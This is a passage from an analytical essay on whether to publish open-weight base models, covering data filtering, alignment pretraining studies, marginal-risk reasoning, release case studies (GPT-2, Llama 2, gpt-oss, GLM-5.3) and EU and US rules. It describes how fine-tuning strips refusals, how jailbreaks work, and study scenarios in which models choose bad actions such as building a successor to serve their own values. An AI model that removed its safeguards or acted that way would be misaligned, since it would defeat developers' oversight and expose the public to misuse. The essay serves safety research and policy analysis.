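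So Moonshot probably met its own standard, which is based on how far its model is from the best closed models. A developer trying to keep a dangerous level of hacking ability out of public weights would have needed a far larger effect.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked so much better for biology because it suits knowledge, where the facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. The swimming pool's locker codes are the extreme case, because a model that has never seen the list cannot work them out from anything else. By contrast, a model could miss every page about knitting charts and still produce decent ones, because it has learned about knitting patterns, grids and counting elsewhere.

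The ability to exploit software flaws is hard to filter out of training data. It requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail, and trying again when the guess is wrong, and ordinary debugging teaches all of these skills. A filter strict enough to remove them would also remove much of what programmers want from the model.

Reinforcement learning widens the difference. A computer can check whether an attempt to break into a test system has worked, so a model can improve through practice without reading anything on the subject. But practice on a computer won't reveal the result of a laboratory study that the model has never read about.

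But the two cases are hard to compare directly. Moonshot intervened late, in a far more capable model, and measured whole tasks, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start and tested isolated facts. Some of the gap may come from security knowledge that K3 had already acquired. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to remove security text from all the pretraining data and measure how much hacking ability the model still gained from general programming data. Filtering may also become less effective for biology as models improve, because a model that reasons well can infer some missing facts from related ones. The Deep Ignorance models were too weak to show this.

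Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own old software, and its filter presumably makes K3.1 Pro a little worse at that too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges the problem and suggests that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. A developer that publishes weights has to choose one version for everybody. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the strongest defences for open weights, but recommend it only alongside other safeguards. They also say that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

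### Pretraining text and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well on dispositions, such as a tendency to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke after safety fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. They tested one of these model families and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning any better. Being abusive takes no specialist knowledge, so a model can learn it from the remaining text. A model may also need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

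Adding text seems to work better than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether base models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. They trained models of the same size and design as the Deep Ignorance models. For one, they removed about 9% of the pretraining data, leaving only basic text about AI. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to build its successor to serve its developers' values or its own.

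| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect carried over to scenarios the added documents did not cover. Tice and colleagues suggest that removal did less because the filtered model had hardly ever seen an AI consider a bad action and reject it, which the good examples often show. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training, or even the last hundredth, gave most of the benefit. After identical post-training, and with a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared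 with 34% for the ordinary model. Scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

A model can easily look good when it only has to pick one of two described actions, and these models were too small to test on real tasks. Tice and colleagues also found that their method gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Other versions of the idea have had some success. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, found that refusals survived tampering better in small models whose pretraining combined several safety measures than in models that relied on refusal training alone. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of pretraining documents. After post-training, its models resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) better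 than the baselines did.

The effect is much weaker when later training examples contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They midtrained a base model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

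The change was hard to spot in conversation because the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Midtraining also did not reliably teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. It raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one, and the gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

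Baines and colleagues put their contrary examples in the training data, but a user of a public base model could put them in the prompt. In Tice and colleagues' main result, bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, which divides the odds of a bad choice by about 8. In the two-speaker example, each sarcastic demonstration shifted the odds by a factor of 4.5. At that rate, two demonstrations would more than cancel the benefit. This is only a rough estimate, because real models respond more slowly to demonstrations and the example's odds describe a belief about who is speaking, not a rate of bad choices. But a prompt has room for hundreds of demonstrations, and whoever runs the base model chooses them.

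## Whether to release a base model

Filtering and alignment pretraining can limit what a base model knows and change how it tends to behave, but the developer still has to decide whether to publish the resulting weights. The case against publishing has five premises:

1. The weights hold a dangerous capability.
2. A prompt or cheap further training can bring it out.
3. The base version lacks the refusals that safety fine-tuning would have added.
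4. Publishing it therefore adds harm beyond what people can already do with other models and tools.
5. That harm is greater than the benefit.

The claim about added harm doesn't follow from the claims before it, despite the word "therefore". Those claims describe one model, but added harm depends on what else people can get, including the assistant version of that model.

### Capabilities that a prompt may not reach

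Many models have no dangerous capabilities to begin with. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to be as good at hacking as they could make it. It still failed in all five simulated computer networks unless it had hints. At least for hacking, this argument matters little to a developer whose model is no better than that. But open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have since become much better at hacking, and a failed test can't prove that a capability is absent.

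If a base model does have the capability, bringing it out may take much more than a prompt. The clearest evidence is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in August 2026. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as the earlier GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training". The table shows some of Z.AI's results on hacking tests, with another open model and two closed ones for comparison. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, and the other two test whether it can exploit flaws, which is harder.

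| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, % | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Post-training more than doubled the ExploitBench score and more than tripled the ExploitGym score, with no change to the base model. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long computer tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. GLM-5.2 was already a post-trained assistant, so the base model alone would presumably score even lower.

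Anyone who had only the base weights would have to train the model in agent skills themselves. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI needed more simulated workspaces for this training than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to build some of them. The model also has 753 billion weights, which makes any training expensive. A base model can therefore be much less dangerous than an assistant with trained agent skills.

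The premise that elicitation takes little effort holds up better for knowledge than for other capabilities, because a prompt can often bring out what a base model knows. It may become truer of other capabilities after release, as post-training methods improve and the data for them becomes more widely available. A base model that is fairly harmless at release may therefore not remain so, even though its weights stay the same.

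### Refusals and the assistant version

A base model's lack of trained refusals matters only if those refusals would have stopped someone. Safety fine-tuning is easy to undo. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero while maintaining its general abilities. If a developer releases the assistant, withholding the base model therefore achieves little, because an assistant with its refusals removed will usually be more useful to a misuser than the base model.

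Outsiders can also turn an assistant back into something like a base model. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a reworked version of the smaller model under the name gpt-oss-20b-base. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* describes it as less constrained than the original and without its reasoning behaviour. It isn't OpenAI's original base model, and some effects of post-training may remain. But it would serve many of the purposes, good and bad, that people want a base model for.

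So the argument is strongest when the developer would otherwise publish nothing from the same pretraining run. If the assistant is already public, the base model gives misusers a second and usually worse starting point. If the developer publishes only the base model, misusers have no other starting point from that run. How much they can do with its weights is then what matters, and the refusals an assistant would have had make little difference.

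### Marginal risk

The claim about added harm concerns what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud, and their success depends on the best tool they have. A developer is deciding whether to release model A, which is well behind the best model people can already download, or model B, which is ahead of it.

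| Best tool available | Success rate | Successful frauds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and books | 2% | 20 |
| Model A | 3% | 30 |
| Best model already downloadable | 6% | 60 |
| Model B | 9% | 90 |

Releasing model A would leave the number of successful frauds at 60 a year, because people who want to commit fraud already have something better. Releasing model B would raise the number to 90, so its marginal harm is 30 frauds a year. Compared with search engines alone, model A would appear to add 10 frauds a year and model B 70.

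The best tool available differs from person to person. If half of the 1,000 people can't run the best downloadable model but can run model A on a laptop, model A raises their success rate from 2% to 3% and adds 5 frauds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has this problem, because it compared models by test scores and left out how easy each one is to run or fine-tune.

The effect also depends on how long a lead lasts. If another developer would have published an equally good model four months later, releasing model B adds about 10 frauds in total. Leads in AI are often about that short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

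However, judging each release only by its marginal risk can make a dangerous series of releases look harmless. Suppose six developers in turn each publish a model that raises the success rate by one percentage point. Each can truthfully report that its release adds only 10 frauds a year, but together they raise the total from the 60 in the table to 120. Both Bengio and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues warn about this. A developer therefore needs a limit on the total level of risk as well as on the increase from its own model.

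The decision to release a model can depend on whether closed models count as existing tools. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 exploited flaws better than every other open model tested but much worse than the best closed ones. It resembles model B if it is compared with other open models, and model A if attackers can use closed models freely. Their access is not entirely free, because a company can watch for misuse and close accounts. How much risk open weights add compared with closed models is still unclear, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

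The same reasoning applies to the base version of model B. Suppose it gives fraudsters a success rate of only 7%, because it lacks the assistant's agent skills. If the assistant is already public and modified copies of it reach 9%, the base version adds no frauds. If the developer publishes only the base version, it adds 10 frauds a year at first, and up to 30 if someone else post-trains it as well as the developer could have.

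### What base weights are good for

Much of what researchers know about post-training comes from comparing base models with their assistant versions, because they can't tell from an assistant's weights alone what came from which stage of training. Lin and colleagues needed both models for their token-by-token comparison, and Laubrock needed both to find that post-training can make a model worse at using information it already has. Yue and colleagues needed base weights to test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base could not.

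Researchers can learn more from base weights when the training data is public too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclosed about pretraining for 41 selected models or groups of models. It classed 27 as open-weight and only 14 as giving substantial access to training code and data. Without that access, a researcher who finds that a base model behaves like an assistant may not be able to tell whether midtraining taught it to.

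A company can also help researchers by giving them access to a base model without publishing its weights, as OpenAI did when it let Zhao and colleagues study the base version of GPT-4. This avoids most of the misuse risk, but the company decides who gets access and can withdraw it, which is a problem when the research might embarrass the company.

Base models also suit people who want to add a language. They can continue pretraining on text in that language and then do their own post-training. They could start from an assistant model instead, but further training tends to weaken what post-training added, including refusals. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says that its Qwen3.5-9B-Base is for fine-tuning, in-context learning experiments and other research or development, "not direct interaction". Qwen trained the chat format's special tokens into the base model so that people could adapt it with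 less compute.

Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. The project illustrates why people want models they control, but it isn't evidence that they need somebody else's base weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, also list support for languages with little training data among the benefits of open weights, but they don't distinguish base models from assistants.

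The benefit most specific to releasing base weights is that others can align the model differently. An assistant comes with its developer's choices about tone, values and when to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues found that assistant versions were often worse than base models at adapting to a particular person's views, so somebody who wants a model to represent many kinds of people may do better to start from the base. A group that doubts the usual safety training can test an alternative on base weights without first undoing the original. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open Swiss model, also makes this easier by providing its supervised fine-tuning examples as a single dataset that others can alter and reuse.

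Nobody has measured these benefits in the same units as the harm. The comparison is hardest when the harm is unlikely but very large, because the decision then depends on small probabilities that no current test can reliably tell apart. Suppose publishing a base model brings 100 units of benefit and might contribute to a disaster that does 50,000 units of harm. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 5 units and publishing looks clearly right, but at 1 in 100 the expected harm is 500 units and publishing looks clearly wrong.

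*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that a developer must not release a model if it can't do so safely. Hardly anyone would object to that, since the dispute is over what counts as safe. The paper's case for deferring risky releases is more useful. A developer can still release a model after a delay but can't undo a release, so uncertainty is a reason to wait if the developer can learn something by waiting.

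### Four release decisions

#### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, its first widely known language model, in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). It worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published a small version immediately, two larger ones over the following months and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

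GPT-2 had no assistant version, so OpenAI's decision concerned only a base model. Publishing in stages let OpenAI and outside researchers watch how people used the smaller models. That helps if misuse of a small model predicts misuse of a larger one, but it can't reveal a danger that appears only at full size. It also made researchers wait nine months for the full model. The concern about misuse looks excessive now that Kimi K3 has almost 1,900 times as many weights, but in 2019 nobody had experience of releasing such models.

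#### Llama 2

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 as both base models and chat models. In the accompanying paper, Meta said it had not filtered the pretraining data aggressively, partly so that the models would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. It advised developers to deploy the models only after significant safety tuning, and to test and tune them for their own applications.

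This approach makes downstream companies responsible for much of the safety work. It is reasonable advice for a company building a product, which has a reputation to protect and may not know how a base model behaves, but it has no effect on someone who wants harmful output. Publishing the base models probably did little to help that person, since the chat models' refusals were so easy to remove.

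#### gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model with "High" capability in biology can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

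Wallace and colleagues answered these questions by attacking the model themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training methods, they made one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and published neither. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

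The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the others. On most of them, some other open model already matched or nearly matched the published gpt-oss. The hacking copy was only slightly better than the original and never beat o3. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the High level and that the marginal risk was small, and released the weights.

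The published version scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them, while the retrained copy exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. Testing only the published version would therefore have greatly understated what the model could do once retrained. The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further than they did.

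A small marginal risk is less reassuring when all the models are close to expert level. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of the estimated expert score. However, the retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

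OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biological text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, with no visible effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without the reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues found a large effect, but they had tried to remove nearly all the hazardous material.

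OpenAI does not appear to have published a base version of gpt-oss. Its model card describes the release as two reasoning models, and Morris would have had little reason to make a base-like version if OpenAI had released the original. The European Open Source AI Index marks base weights as available, but that entry seems to refer to the reasoning models. A base release would have needed its own test, because Wallace and colleagues started from a model that had already undergone extensive post-training.

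Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework, without external oversight, and compared it with other models that keep improving. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Relying on marginal risk works less well when only some developers measure it, because a careless release raises the baseline for everyone else's next decision.

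#### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI acknowledged that once it released the weights, it would have no control over how people used or modified the model. The licence requires a security review for companies with more than \$10 billion in revenue, as Lambert notes, but this is unlikely to stop criminals.

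The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.AI claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Publishing the weights can help defenders too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused the requests.

Two weeks is short, though, because many harms would take longer to show up, particularly when only vetted partners have access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends publishing weights only after a closed release has run for long enough without substantial harm. Even a known flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published fixes for Firefox into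 working attacks before users had received the update.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading hacking skills would probably speed up the threat significantly. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with Z.AI, just as Z.AI has an interest in presenting open weights as good for defenders. In July, the American and British AI safety institutes found that an older model, Kimi K3, could not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on 20 on average (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes both). That finding offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which did much better than Kimi K3 on Z.AI's run of the same test.

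### Base versions in 2026

Developers of leading open-weight models now differ on whether to publish the base version. DeepSeek lists a base version of V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, alongside the assistant version. Alibaba published base versions of at least some sizes of Qwen3.5, and Arcee AI published two base versions of Trinity Large.

Moonshot released a base version of its trillion-weight Kimi K2 in July 2025, but its Hugging Face collection for *Kimi K2.5* and the model page for *Kimi K3*, both from 2026, list only the post-trained models. Z.AI's collection for *GLM-5* has no base version either, and the page for GLM-5.3 mentions the shared base model without offering it for download. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were tied as the best open-weight models on the independent tester Artificial Analysis's index in August 2026, were therefore both available only without their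 base models.

Neither company gives a reason on its model pages for withholding the base model. Safety seems an unlikely reason for Z.AI, which published a post-trained model with much stronger hacking skills than the base model would have had. A commercial motive is plausible, since a rival could post-train the base model into a competing product without first having to undo earlier post-training.

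Low demand may also have been a reason. On one Hugging Face listing, the base version of Kimi K2 had about 4,700 downloads, compared with 96,300 for the original assistant and 220,000 for a later reasoning version (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025)). Few people can run a model with a trillion weights, and fewer can post-train one. But a handful of research groups could produce most of the scientific value of a base release while adding little to its download count.

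## What risk frameworks and laws ask of a weight release

Developers still largely decide whether to publish a base model, but a growing number of risk frameworks and laws set conditions for releasing weights. The result of an assessment depends largely on which version of the model the developer has to assess. An assistant that refuses dangerous requests can do well when tested as published, even if a few hours of retraining would change the result. A base model has no standard published behaviour to test, because what it does depends on the document it is continuing.

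### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published the most detailed framework for weight releases. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and three at Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3. The framework is voluntary and covers only open-weight models that are close to the best available models in a risky area. It addresses misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

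They consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm, but offer no formula for combining these factors. The same weights could be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable later, for instance if companies that sell synthetic DNA start screening every order.

Tse and colleagues accept testing a closed model as customers will use it, with its system prompt, refusals and monitoring in place. They want developers of open-weight models to estimate what a well-resourced outsider could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, or "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". They also want lower capability thresholds for open weights, but do not say how much lower.

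These two adjustments partly overlap. If the limit for closed models on some test of a dangerous skill is 60, and an open model scores 45 as published and 65 after retraining, a developer that applied that limit to the published version would release it. Either testing the retrained copy or lowering the limit to 40 would prevent the release. Doing both would also rule out a model that reaches only 50 after retraining. Some extra caution makes sense, since the developer of an open model can't monitor use or close accounts. But Tse and colleagues also justify the lower threshold on the grounds that outsiders can modify the model, which the retraining test already takes into account.

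They distinguish four kinds of actor. The table's middle column summarises how they describe each one, and the last column applies that description to a public base model.

| Actor | Means | What a base model would offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | Knowledge and short answers that a copied prompt can bring out |
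| Skilled developers | A single machine and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models | A simple assistant trained on public examples |
| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning and the engineering needed to build agents | An assistant with some agent skills |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Most of what the developer's own post-training could add |

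Publishing weights gives all four groups access at once. Tse and colleagues think the connections between these groups matter more than any one group, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish a copy that ordinary users then run.

The developer finally places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, both for the original and for versions that others might make | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for effects through whatever feedback is available |
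| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offer an API while assessing a weight release |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

A company with a closed yellow-zone model could rely on identity checks and filters, but the developer of an open model has to restrict the release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's delay in publishing GLM-5.3 as an example. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

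### Applying it to a base model

The framework has no separate provision for models that have only been pretrained. Its green-zone definition mentions "the base model", but there the term means the original release that others modify.

Some of the framework's advice applies well to a developer who wants to publish a base model that a thousand-token prompt can turn into a passable assistant. Tse and colleagues tell developers to consider the whole range of versions that outsiders might make, and to test again after any material change in post-training. The developer therefore couldn't simply reuse test results for the assistant version.

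Their method for estimating the remaining risk doesn't carry over to base models, which have no safety training. They write that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after release, so the estimate depends largely on how well that training survives. Elsewhere they recognise that the effects of data filtering also remain in the weights, and for a base model this filtering may be the only safeguard to assess.

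Testing a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it usually also accounts for what people could do with prompts alone. With plenty of data, fine-tuning tends to get at least as much out of a model as a prompt can, so a model that stays harmless after a thorough attempt is unlikely to become dangerous through prompting. But a small fine-tuning attempt could mislead, because prompting can beat fine-tuning when examples are few, as Zhao and colleagues found. A prompt can also contain technical papers that the model never saw in training. A worst-case test should therefore include the best available prompts, with relevant documents attached.

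The fine-tuning test doesn't measure how many people can reach the result. Two base models could both score 70 on a dangerous task after fine-tuning, while with only a prompt, one scores 20 and the other 65. They have the same upper limit, but anyone who can copy a prompt can get nearly all of the second model's capability from the day of release. Tse and colleagues include ordinary users, but mainly as people who use ready-made tools to get around an assistant's safeguards, which a base model doesn't have.

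This difference may not last long, because once somebody publishes a fine-tuned copy of the first model, ordinary users can run that instead. It matters more for a model so large that few people can train it, or for an unusual task that no published copy handles well. Developers could show the difference by reporting a separate result for each of the four actors.

### Agreement among other guidance

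Other guidance also recommends testing what outsiders could do to the weights. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* singled out two measures as especially important: data filtering, which reduces the risk of a release, and full-access audits, which measure it. In these audits, testers can retrain the model as well as send it questions. The institute calls a worst-case test with hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. It also notes that developers can still slow the spread of a harmful model by taking it down and offering a safer replacement.

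Casper and colleagues found that developers rarely report testing their models after tampering with them. They read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, but only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. None mentioned a staged release. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have done more than they reported.

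Their paper leaves out ordinary tests of a model's inputs and outputs, on the grounds that these are no different for open and closed models. That is reasonable for assistants but leaves a gap for base models, because prompting is the simplest way to bring out what the weights contain, and companies rarely offer the public a base model through a closed service.

The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also prioritises pre-release testing for deliberate retraining (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It reports that such tests are still uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

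The four documents may well be right, but they aren't four separate judgements, because the people behind them are connected. Casper and Galeev were both lead writers of the Singapore Consensus. Galeev also worked on the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, and Casper gave feedback on it. Tse sat on the steering committee in Singapore, and several of Casper's co-authors work at the UK institute.

Risk frameworks and laws also haven't settled how hard a tester should try to attack a model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure attacks in tokens, training steps, computing power or effort, which makes results difficult to compare. Trying every possible attack would cost too much. Outsiders can also merge models, remove parts of them or train another model on their answers, and a safeguard that survives one of these methods may fail against another. The guidance on testing open weights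 doesn't give a separate procedure for base models, so a developer has to decide how much prompting counts as a fair attempt.

### Washington and open weights

An earlier American policy, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, came close to judging models by their weights. Its definition of powerful models included those that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. The order also asked for advice on powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave that advice in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the NTIA saw no need at the time to restrict companies from making key components of powerful AI systems widely available. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. President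 Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Officials next considered restrictions that depended mainly on where a model came from. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department discussed in 2025 whether to put Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans, but the success of a new Kimi model in July 2026 revived them.

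The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials then considered sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off and turned to promoting American open models.

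The White House's new framework for reviewing advanced AI also leaves out open models. Officials finalised it in August 2026, and companies can use it to voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under its text, the framework should not be read as restricting open models that are already public. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also describe the exemption. However, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open weights. The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what it covers as an unanswered question.

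If testing is meant to find dangers before release, this exemption is hard to justify, because that is the last chance to stop an open model. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, though critics of the administration thought that policy might also fail. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators argued that the administration's unpredictable treatment of American models gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones.

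In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later proposals that would instead let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. How much testing under these bills would reveal about open-weight models depends on whether testers retrain the models or only prompt them.

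The administration's retreat also reflects a practical limit. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A government can stop a cloud company from hosting a model much more easily than it can find a copy on a private computer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether the developer offers them through an API or as a download. Developers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's architecture and use, are exempt from some documentation duties. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

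This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Their developers have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights, all in use, and 15 trillion training tokens would come to $9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the limit. Pretraining often accounts for most of this total, so a base model can exceed the limit before anyone turns it into an assistant. The Act therefore covers large base models without needing a special rule for them.

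A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter calls for developers to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly, for example through fine-tuning and prompt engineering, and to draw out at least as much in testing as likely misusers could. This is closer to evaluating everything in the weights than the published version alone. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation more before an open model's release because developers can't easily monitor it afterward.

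The rule for people who modify a model is poorly suited to prompting and light fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues explain that a modifier takes on a provider's duties after significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a change as significant when it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

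Removing refusals takes far less than a third of a model's original training. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, a third would be about 180 billion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as many as a 300-step attack uses. Prompting requires no training. Even turning a base model into a full assistant could fall below that threshold, since Lambert estimated that post-training was only about 5% of the total for DeepSeek R1. A company that sells a product built on the model may have other duties under the Act, but the original developer usually remains the model's only provider.

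### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. It does not distinguish between base models and assistants.

Any developer of such a model has to publish a report when releasing it, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million also have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results for each new model. Because developers choose the tests themselves, a developer could comply after testing only the published version, as long as it followed its own framework and described the assessment accurately.

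The law requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, a duty that has no purpose once they publish the weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles a test of marginal risk, but a developer can't cite another company's open model as the existing source.

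Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A developer may notice an incident in its own records if the model is closed, but if the weights are open, it may find out only from a victim, researcher or journalist.

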